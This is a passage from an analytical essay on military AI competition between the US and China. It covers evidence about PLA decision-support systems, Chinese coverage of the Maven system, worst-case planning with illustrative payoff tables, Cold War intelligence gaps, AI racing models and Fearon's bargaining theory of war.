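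In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Kania called the military side of China's rise in AI "relatively opaque" and studied it through open Chinese-language sources, which researchers outside government still depend on. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the US government to prioritise gathering intelligence on China's military AI and comparing it with America's own. That advice suggests that the government's knowledge was also incomplete.

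The PLA has particularly strong reasons to want decision support systems. It has not fought a war in decades and has never fought with its present equipment and organisation. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and worry that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. They want AI to anticipate an enemy's movements and make up for the lack of combat experience. But a commander who has never fought may find it harder to recognise bad advice from such a system.

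### What the procurement notices show

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model, then reviewed a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

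Several requests concerned command and control directly. One was for software to forecast certain kinds of events by sorting reports of when, where and how earlier ones happened. Another was for help for commanders planning responses to major international and domestic events. A third was for a system to automatically match intelligence from different sources by the location of the target, which Maven also does. A fourth was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike.

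These requests are good evidence of what parts of the PLA want, but much weaker evidence of what it has. Many involve small sums and timelines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of prototypes and rapid experiments. None was for a major weapon system. The PLA may well keep its most important projects out of public notices, in which case 9,000 requests could give a misleading idea of its priorities. The wording can also mislead, since the Chinese word for "target" may refer to any object a sensor is trying to detect, and an "algorithm" for following satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics without any AI. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so readers can't easily check a quotation.

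Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests, since they show that a supplier has agreed to do the work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* summarises the paper's figures: 1,560 organisations won at least one award, 338 won more than one, and suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts. Dividing the awards by the requests would not give a reliable success rate, because the PLA may not publish every award and one request can lead to several.

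Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to Chin in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that would let many different sensors guide many different weapons at sea. Others dealt with tracking fast-moving targets and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies. An analyst can learn from the contract notices who is working on the problem and roughly when they started, but not whether the kill web works or whether any fleet has connected its ships to it.

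A rival can learn even less from spending totals. In October 2021, CSET judged that the PLA was investing about as much in AI as the US military, but left open how this would affect the military balance. Two forces could spend the same amount on AI and integrate it as differently as the two navies described earlier.

### Fielded, tested and advertised systems

Much confusion about Chinese military AI comes from treating all of these projects as if they were at the same stage. The strongest evidence of fielding concerns sensors. The Department of Defense says that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. The Decoder reports that PLA officers and soldiers also already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, which is preparation for war rather than command of forces in one.

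Other systems are in trials. The Department of Defense reports that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training. Most of the decision support software in the CSET study is at an earlier stage, with only a request on the public record. China also puts some hardware on display. In November 2024 it unveiled two long-range radars that the Department of Defense expects to improve the PLA's awareness of its surroundings. The unveiling proves that the radars exist, but not that any unit has them or that they feed a common network.

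Claims about commercial language models need the same care. US officials wrote that Chinese models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. They also wrote that a system of conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks gives the PLA an "opportunity" to put commercial breakthroughs into military systems, but they did not say that the PLA has done so. Probasco and colleagues cite evidence that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips.

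DeepSeek is one of the best-known Chinese developers of such models. The suspicion that smuggled chips reached the company doesn't show that any Chinese commander receives plans from a DeepSeek model. To show that, an analyst would need to know which version the PLA had installed, on which network and for what task, and whether the staff acted on its answers. The task matters because an officer who uses DeepSeek might be summarising foreign news or choosing targets.

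The evidence suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely, has a large and growing supply of sensor data, and wants to use AI to make decisions faster. It doesn't show whether the PLA has an equivalent of Maven in daily use across its commands.

### What Chinese experts say about their own problems

Chinese military authors are often frank about the PLA's weaknesses. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics, published between 2020 and 2022. Many of them saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but feared the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it. Several doubted the PLA could build trustworthy AI or keep its communications working in an intense war. They also worried about its high-end sensors, its standards and testing, and how it collects and manages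 military data.

An earlier Pentagon report, quoted by DefenseScoop, said PLA researchers had complained that the PLA lacked staff with the language skills and cultural understanding to produce convincing material for foreign audiences. The report suggested that generative AI might make up for this. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick doubts whether the PLA has the technically skilled workforce it needs, and suggests that its centralised decision-making may limit what it gains from decision support systems.

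These accounts deserve some weight because they come from people closer to the PLA than any foreign analyst. But those people may have reasons to emphasise certain problems. An engineer who wants money for testing has an incentive to call current testing inadequate, and an officer may find it safer to criticise data standards than the judgement of superiors. The 59 articles also predate most of the recent progress in language models. A complaint about an algorithm from 2021 is probably no longer accurate, but one about scattered data could still be, since organisations change slowly.

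### Russia

Because Russia is at war, outsiders can get evidence from its captured equipment that they lack for China. Ukrainian engineers can take apart a captured drone and look for a camera, a processor and perhaps software that recognises targets. This may show what the drone can do without an operator. It shows much less about whether a Russian headquarters uses software to choose targets, because the computers that would hold that evidence are far behind the front.

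The Department of Defense says China's PLA is also drawing lessons from both sides of the war in Ukraine, including on AI and unmanned systems. Probasco and colleagues found a request for software to quickly translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images. Any of these observers may learn a lot about Russian methods, but those methods may change within a month.

The best-known precedent for delegated authority is the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It shows that Moscow was once willing to consider such an arrangement, but a rival can't infer from it what authority Russia gives to software now.

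### How the Chinese military press reads Maven

Chinese analysts have a great deal of published material on Maven and must decide how much of it to believe. On 12 October 2026 the PLA's official newspaper ran an article on the system by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. It also appeared on the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, as *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to advance its intelligent transformation").

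Zhang and Li get the administrative facts right, including the March 2026 memo that ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme. They infer from this that Maven has become standing infrastructure for joint command, which is reasonable given how many American commands use it.

Their account of what Maven achieves is less reliable. They write that it merges data from land, sea, air, space, electronic and cyber sensors into one continuous picture and has effectively removed the barriers between the services' data. But US government auditors found in April 2025 that restrictive data rules were still holding back the Pentagon's wider plan to link its forces, and Marine units at every level got access to Maven only 11 days before the article appeared.

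Zhang and Li's description of the fighting also largely leaves people out. They write that in the Iran campaign, Maven quickly screened more than 1,000 key targets, cut the time from detection to strike to minutes, and automated damage assessment and planning for follow-up strikes. Publicly, Americans have claimed only that Maven helped US forces strike that many targets on the first day, and in the procedure CSIS describes, analysts still confirm the detections and assess the damage. Zhang and Li also write that in the US operation against Venezuela, Maven used a command platform at sea to direct forces autonomously. A Chinese planner who believed all of this would expect a much more automated opponent than the public American evidence supports. The planner might still be right, since the Pentagon has not published everything Maven does.

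The article introduces its combat examples with "according to foreign media" and does not name the outlets, which creates a risk of circular evidence. The Western press may turn a company's demonstration into a claim about its system, a Chinese newspaper may repeat the claim, and an American analyst may later cite the Chinese newspaper as a sign of how good the system is.

Zhang and Li also criticise Maven. They write that its recognition gets markedly worse under strong jamming, in cities and against camouflage, which is plausible given its poor results outside deserts in earlier tests. They warn that storing secret data centrally makes it vulnerable, that too much output could overload commanders, and that allies' data laws make cross-border sharing fragile. Germany's refusal to buy Maven for its own forces is consistent with the last warning.

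It is hard to know how closely the article matches what Chinese military intelligence believes. An official newspaper may portray a rival as impressive to persuade PLA officers that they need to modernise faster. American officials who want money for AI have a similar reason to stress Chinese progress. Bresnick wants the United States to "right-size the threat" by understanding the PLA's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

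### Why outsiders and owners both get it wrong

Demonstrations tend to make systems look better than they are. The developer picks the problem and prepares the data, and nobody is jamming the communication links. Viewers may leave out these conditions when they repeat the result, much as people left out the qualifications when they repeated the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

Secrecy usually leads analysts to underestimate a rival, because they can easily leave an undisclosed capability out of an assessment. But it can also lead them to fill the gap with whatever they fear most. The lack of public evidence for a Chinese equivalent of Maven could mean that no such system exists or that the PLA has hidden it well. How strongly the lack of evidence suggests that there is no system depends on how likely the PLA would be to reveal one by accident, which nobody outside China knows with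 any confidence.

The owner of a system knows its settings but may not know how well it will work in a war. In October 2023 China removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu. According to the Department of Defense, the reason was probably corruption in weapons procurement when he ran the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Chinese leaders therefore have an extra reason to doubt that they got what they paid for, and the experts' complaints about weak testing suggest that they might not find out until they need the equipment.

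The United States has an advantage in having used Maven in a real campaign, but it could not infer from good results against Iran how Maven would perform against an opponent with better jammers, more decoys and the ability to attack the data centres.

The PLA tries to make up for its lack of combat experience by training against "blue forces", units that imitate the equipment, organisation and tactics of the US military. The value of this training depends on how accurate the imitation is. If the blue force copies Maven as Zhang and Li's article describes it, PLA commanders may practise against an opponent that is faster and more automated than the real one, and draw the wrong conclusions about both Maven and their own software.

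## How uncertainty leads to worst-case planning and faster fielding

The officers across the border from the naval base must make some decisions before they know what its software does, including how many aircraft to keep armed, how close to the coast to fly, and who may open fire. An example with invented numbers shows how careful officers can end up preparing for capabilities their rival probably doesn't have.

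### The planner's choice

Suppose a planner on their staff thinks the base's AI integration is either shallow or deep. Shallow integration means the software labels contacts and people do the rest, while deep integration means it finds aircraft, picks targets and passes orders to missile batteries within seconds. The planner can recommend low readiness, with ordinary patrols under ordinary rules, or high readiness, with armed aircraft in the air day and night, early jamming, and permission for pilots to fire without asking. The table measures losses of money, equipment and lives on a single scale, where 100 is a lost battle.

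| | Integration is shallow | Integration is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Low readiness | 0 | 100 |
| High readiness | 10 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that integration is deep. The expected loss is 100p with low readiness and 10(1 − p) + 20p, or 10 + 10p, with high readiness. High readiness therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. If a planner puts p at 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20 with low readiness and 12 with high readiness, so high readiness is the better choice even though integration is probably shallow.

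A worst-case planner instead ignores the probability of deep integration, looks only at the larger loss in each row, which is 100 for low readiness and 20 for high, and picks the row where it is smaller. If the chance of deep integration were 1 per cent, the average loss would be 1 with low readiness and about 10 with high, but a worst-case planner would still choose high readiness. The rule is attractive when nobody can say what the probability is. It also protects the planner, since people are more likely to lose their jobs over a surprise attack than over wasted fuel.

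The example so far assumes that the rival does not react. But the commander at the naval base will notice the armed patrols and the jamming, and may respond with more missiles or looser firing rules. If this response adds 30 to the planner's loss, whether integration was shallow or deep, the loss from high readiness rises to 40 or 50. High readiness then has the lower expected loss only if p is above 4/9, about 44 per cent. At 20 per cent the planner should now prefer low readiness, which has an expected loss of 20, against 42 for high readiness. The worst-case rule still favours high readiness, because its largest possible loss is 50, against 100 for low readiness. A worst-case planner would switch to low readiness only if the rival's reaction added more than 80 to the loss.

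If the base reacts by giving its software more authority, p, the chance of deep integration, could also rise from 20 to 50 per cent. High readiness would then lead to an average loss of 45, compared with 50 for low readiness, so the base's behaviour would seem to prove the planner's original advice correct.

The answers depend heavily on the losses. Between nuclear powers, the loss from being caught unprepared might be 1,000 instead of 100. If the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 44 per cent to about 4 per cent. But they probably would not, because the loss from provoking a nuclear-armed rival could also be far greater than the 30 assumed for its reaction.

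### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers within a few years, and Congress paid for more American ones. U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, found no sign of a force that large, and the Soviets never built one.

The missile gap was a similar mistake about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that by 1957 the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete, but they built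 missiles faster instead.

In 1961, after satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory, a US intelligence estimate found only four Soviet ICBMs in place, all on low alert at a test site, according to The American Prospect (1994). Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American total at 40 missiles, while The American Prospect gives 185 by that autumn, perhaps because the two counted at different times or included different missiles. Robert McNamara, who became US secretary of defense that January, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he and his deputy needed about three or four weeks to establish that the gap was the reverse of what people had believed. He remembered about 6,000 American nuclear warheads against 300 Soviet ones. The American Prospect gives a lower figure of over 3,400 deliverable American bombs, but all these accounts put the United States far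 ahead.

The build-up continued after the better estimate, and the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for building them, the programme should have shrunk after 1961. But the missile gap had been a major issue in the 1960 election campaign, and the Air Force, which had estimated Soviet missile numbers so high, would operate the new American missiles. Uncertainty about the Soviet Union made it easier to argue for missiles that some people wanted anyway.

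### Planning against a threat nobody had seen

McNamara's method of planning could also justify a large force after the gap had disappeared. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. The word "plausible" excludes threats the Soviet Union had no technical means of creating. His department applied the idea formally in a budget memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, which assessed US forces against the threat that officials expected and separately against a "higher than expected" one.

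The higher-than-expected threat combined a full-scale Soviet missile defence with large Soviet missiles, each carrying several independently aimed warheads. The Pentagon sped up development of a new submarine missile, Poseidon, partly to hedge against this threat. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara admitted that nobody had yet seen evidence of a Soviet multiple-warhead programme, and added that the United States might not see any until about three years before the Soviet Union deployed such weapons in significant numbers.

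That delay is probably the best argument for worst-case planning. If a country needs five years to build a response and will get three years' warning, waiting for proof leaves it exposed for two years. Software shortens both periods, so it is unclear whether the argument is stronger or weaker for AI. A rival might change how much authority its software has overnight, but the other country might be able to update its own software in a week.

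McNamara's higher-than-expected case was half right. The Soviet Union deployed multiple warheads in the 1970s, but it never built the nationwide missile defence, which a 1972 treaty with the United States ruled out. The ordinary estimates had also been too low in one respect. Intelligence analysts had expected 514 to 582 Soviet launchers by the 1968 fiscal year, and McNamara raised this to between 600 and 700. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, he noted that Soviet deployment of protected ICBMs had exceeded the previous year's forecast but stayed within the higher-than-expected case.

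But the Soviet Union then had to plan against the American hedge. McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* recounts his argument in the 1967 speech that a heavy American missile defence would give Moscow a strong reason to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. These added weapons correspond to the extra 30 in the readiness example. In the same speech he announced a smaller defence directed at China. Time magazine quoted a RAND expert who thought the decision was more diplomatic than defensive, because the United States had been "missing a card" at the top level of world politics. A government may cite a foreign threat to justify a weapon that it also wants for bargaining.

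### The Soviet search for signs of surprise attack

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, which they collected through a programme called RYAN. By 1984 or 1985 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had listed 292 indicators that might precede an attack, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. The CIA (1997) later judged that the fear was closer to genuine, though some Western observers had thought it was propaganda.

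RYAN also had a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review that the government later released in part, describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets believed had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated the data, and monthly reports went to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership.

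The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. Soviet experts thought a score of 60 would be safe and 70 more comfortable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

This score measured Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they had assumed from the start that the United States might strike first if it had decisive superiority. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore look like a greater danger of nuclear war, even if US intentions had not changed. Collecting more data would have made the score more precise without testing that assumption.

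It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo based contingency plans on the model's results, and the model was apparently not tied to military operations. Still, almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that they would find a numerical answer appealing.

Soviet officials also misjudged particular weapons. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of the American Pershing II missile at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that its deployment in Europe in late 1983 cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany.

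The Americans made the opposite mistake about Soviet fears. In US intelligence estimates from May and August 1984, analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated the leaders' statements as propaganda. The Board thought the evidence did not support such confidence. It wanted analysts to write out each major interpretation and rate both how likely it was to be true and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it.

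This is close to the expected-loss rule in the readiness example. An analyst in 1984 could have thought propaganda was the more likely explanation and still advised caution, because ignoring a real fear of attack would have been so dangerous. In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the officers running the exercise did not respond. The Board thought this caution was right, but that the officers had acted on instinct because nobody had given them guidance. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

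### Joint networks and precision warfare

A similar sequence may be under way with command networks. After the United States publicised its plan to link the sensors and weapons of all its services, the PLA began discussing a concept called multi-domain precision warfare in 2021. As the Department of Defense described it to Congress in 2022, the PLA would use networked sensors and command systems, helped by big data and AI, to quickly find weak points in the American operational system. Forces from several domains, such as air, sea, space and cyberspace, would then strike those points together.

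An American planner who reads this has good reasons to add spare communication links, speed up decisions and let units act alone when they lose contact with headquarters. A Chinese planner may see the same changes as signs that American forces are faster and have delegated more to machines. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was already worried about this kind of pressure in 2016. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

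It is harder to show that either country has reacted to the other. The Chinese concept is aimed at an American system, and Chinese military writers follow Maven closely, which makes some reaction likely. But the PLA has other reasons to want AI in its headquarters, including its lack of combat experience and its leaders' distrust of their commanders. Several years before the PLA began discussing precision warfare, Chinese scholars had also written about a battlefield "singularity", in which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

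The American side is just as mixed. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, who warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Roper can't have been responding to the PLA's new concept, which the PLA took up a year later. Scharre also points out that officials who want a slow bureaucracy to adopt AI may be reluctant to call the technology immature. A foreign competitor obviously helps their case. Congress receives the Pentagon's reports on China and also has to approve the money for Maven.

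The Pentagon would probably have tried to combine its data even without a Chinese programme, because its analysts were comparing printouts and its best fighter jets could not communicate with each other. Fear of China more likely affected how fast the Pentagon moved and how much authority it is willing to give software.

### How racing shortens testing

Suppose an army plans to test its new targeting software for 12 months, then hears that a rival may field something similar in six. The last six months of testing now seem risky, because the army can easily imagine fighting without the software but can't imagine faults that nobody has found yet. It may well drop the hardest tests, such as operating under jamming or against an opponent who plants false data, because they come last, once the software works in easier conditions.

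Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, as an example of the danger of shortened testing. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

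No foreign rival was pushing the military to field the V-22 quickly, so the case shows what happens when testing is cut short but not that international competition leads militaries to cut it. It also suggests that a military could end its race with China and still field software too early because of a budget deadline. A military can also rush the stage that matters for safety even when it is slow overall. The F-35, Scharre's other example, went into production before its first test flight, although the whole programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

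Commanders also have a reason to resist fielding systems too early, because they want equipment that works. But using software helps to find its faults. An army that first uses a new system to order spare parts may learn more in six months than it would from another six months of laboratory testing. This argument for early use is much weaker for software that chooses targets, because the first serious fault may kill somebody.

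Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a table of payoffs. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match the best humans at every mental task, but the logic also applies to command systems. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

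Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account because it leaves out the risks that racing creates even for the winner. They think racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but that governments can influence the rival's decision. A government that assumes its rival will race can help cause it to do so, as the planner did by recommending high readiness.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

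If the rival doesn't react, free information can only help the planner in the readiness example. With a 20 per cent chance of deep integration, high readiness has an expected loss of 12. A perfectly reliable spy would reduce this to 4, because the planner could choose low readiness whenever integration was shallow. But free information may hurt the planner when both sides learn about each other and adjust.

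*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

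A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level.

The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams with enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if both teams know everything. A team that doesn't know its relative position has little reason to think that cutting safety will win it the race. If two teams know they are nearly level, each can see that a small cut would win. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but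 at these values the extra risk from close races outweighs the reduction in risk from one-sided races.

The result can reverse when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows even its own capability, but that is hardly a policy option because an armed force already knows something about its own software.

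Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has about a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a small lead improves the odds less and states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less.

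Command networks seem more likely to have low values of m. Integration depends on data, training, procedures and luck, and a slightly better network would not reliably win a war. If so, rivals would usually be safer knowing more about each other. But states act on what they believe about m, and some leaders talk as though small leads decide everything. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI would be "the ruler of the world". A government that believes this may take fewer safety precautions when it learns that a rival is close, even if a small lead matters less than it thinks.

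Emery-Xu and colleagues try to match their results to history. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and they spent more on their own programme and pursued it more urgently. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided a race. The missile gap is their example of a dangerous race with private information, but it fits less well. The states in their model may not know a rival's capability, but they never hold false beliefs about the range of possibilities, as the US Air Force did, partly because Khrushchev was lying. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a lagging state will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, which suggests that hostility matters at least as much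 as information.

These models give reasons why openness could backfire, but a government can't use them to estimate how likely that is. They assume a race is a single contest with a winner, whereas armies keep changing their software for years. They also assume a disaster harms everyone equally. If a command system mistook an airliner for a bomber, most of the harm would fall on the passengers and the country that fired, unless the mistake started a war.

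### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and may reach 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic example. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget.

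The figure is old, and it measures the size of AI spending, whereas Wallace's test concerns how fast total military spending grows. Still, the conclusion was reasonable for 2020, because spending on that scale could not have driven the whole defence budget up by 10 per cent a year. The larger problem is that spending may be the wrong measure. A battleship is expensive, but an army can give software permission to fire for almost nothing. Two countries could compete dangerously by delegating more authority to software without a noticeable change in either defence budget.

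Scharre accepts much of this. He thinks "security dilemma" is a better description, and warns that one state's faster automation could push others to automate to keep up, leaving all of them with less control. He also thinks officials who talk about an AI arms race give other countries a reason to skip tests. It is less clear that the label makes war more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether arms races lead to war as mixed, with later studies finding a link for only some kinds of race.

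A defence official could reply that underestimating a rival also leads to deaths. American officials made this mistake in 1950 when they dismissed the possibility that China would intervene in Korea, and the war lasted until 1953. An air force that assumes an enemy's battle network is slow may send pilots into range of missiles that fire within seconds. In the readiness example, a 50 per cent chance of deep integration would be enough to justify high readiness, even with the rival's reaction included, so the official does not have to believe that deep integration is likely.

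The reply is sound, but it doesn't always lead to high readiness, because the planner may have more than two choices. The neighbouring air force could buy decoys, give its aircraft better warning receivers and practise flying without radio contact, without moving any closer to the base. Suppose the loss from these measures is 5 if integration is shallow and 40 if it is deep, and the rival sees no reason to react. The largest loss is then 40, compared with 50 for high readiness once the rival has reacted, so even a worst-case planner should choose these measures. They also have a lower expected loss than low readiness once the chance of deep integration passes 1 in 13.

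## Why hidden capabilities can make a crisis harder to settle

The planner near the naval base was preparing for a possible war. In a crisis, two governments want the same thing and must either share it or fight over it. Each still knows little about the other's capabilities, but in this situation assuming the worst can sometimes prevent a war.

Wars are costly, so two governments that foresee how a war would probably end should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to. He imagines two states disputing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so each expects $30 from fighting. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. But if each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split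 of $100 can give both that much.

Two rational governments with the same information should not both be certain of victory. Fearon therefore traces disagreements about who would win to private information, which includes what a government knows about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight. Private information can cause a war only if the governments also have a reason to lie or stay silent, because otherwise they could tell each other the truth.

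### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B's leaders know how deeply their forces have integrated AI, but A's leaders do not. B would win a war with probability 0.4 if its integration is shallow and 0.7 if it is deep. B therefore expects 40 − 10 = 30 from war if its integration is shallow and 70 − 10 = 60 if it is deep. A makes one offer, and B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much as it expects from fighting.

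| A's offer to B | B is shallow | B is deep |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | B accepts, A keeps 70 | War, A expects 20 |
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being deep. Offering 30 gives A an average of 70(1 − q) + 20q, or 70 − 50q, while offering 60 always gives it 40. Offering 30 is therefore better for A whenever q is below 0.6. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is deep, the low offer gives it 60 on average and the safe offer gives it 40. A therefore takes the risk of offering 30, and if its estimate is right, one in five such crises ends in war.

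Neither side wants that war. A expects only 20 from fighting a deep B. If A had known that B was deep and offered 65, A would have kept 35, and B would have received 5 more than it expects from war.

As q rises towards 60 per cent, war becomes more likely, because A keeps making a low offer to a rival that is increasingly likely to refuse it. Above 60 per cent, A offers 60 and B accepts, so there is no war. War in this model therefore comes from underestimating the rival. If A always assumes the worst, it offers 60 every time and never has to fight. But if B is shallow, A gives up 30 more than necessary and keeps 40, less than the 50 it could have expected from fighting.

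A's willingness to gamble also depends on what war would cost it. If war cost A 50 instead of 10, A would make the low offer only if it thought the chance of deep integration was below one in three. Fearon proves more generally that when a rival's costs of war are hidden and A's own costs are low enough, A's best offer always carries some risk of war.

In this example, private information makes war possible but not certain. When q is 20 per cent, four crises in five end peacefully, even though A is equally ignorant in all of them. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

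### When assuming the worst makes war more likely

Worst-case planning did more harm in the readiness example because the planner responded to fear with armed patrols and jamming, which frightened the rival. In this case A responds with a larger offer, which B has no reason to fear. Real governments often make offers and military preparations at the same time. If A concedes territory and also puts its missile batteries on alert, B may pay more attention to the batteries.

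A first-strike advantage can rule out a settlement even when both sides know each other's strength. Suppose everyone knows that A and B are evenly matched if they attack at the same time, but that whoever strikes first has a 65 per cent chance of winning, perhaps because the opening attack wrecks the other's command network. After subtracting 10 for the losses of war, either side can expect 65 − 10 = 55 from striking first. A settlement would have to give each of them at least 55, or 110 in total, but there is only 100 to share. Offering B more would leave A with less and a stronger reason to attack. If both governments wrongly believe that striking first gives this large an advantage, that belief could be enough to start a war.

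Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because neither side can credibly promise not to attack. He doubts that it often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they didn't conclude that war would come whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage more likely narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. If the side that strikes first has a 55 per cent chance of winning, A and B can still agree on any split that gives each between 45 and 55. With no first-strike advantage, the range would be 40 to 60.

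Concessions can also strengthen a rival for the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. A major reason was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The two countries went to war, although in Fearon's account both clearly wished to avoid it.

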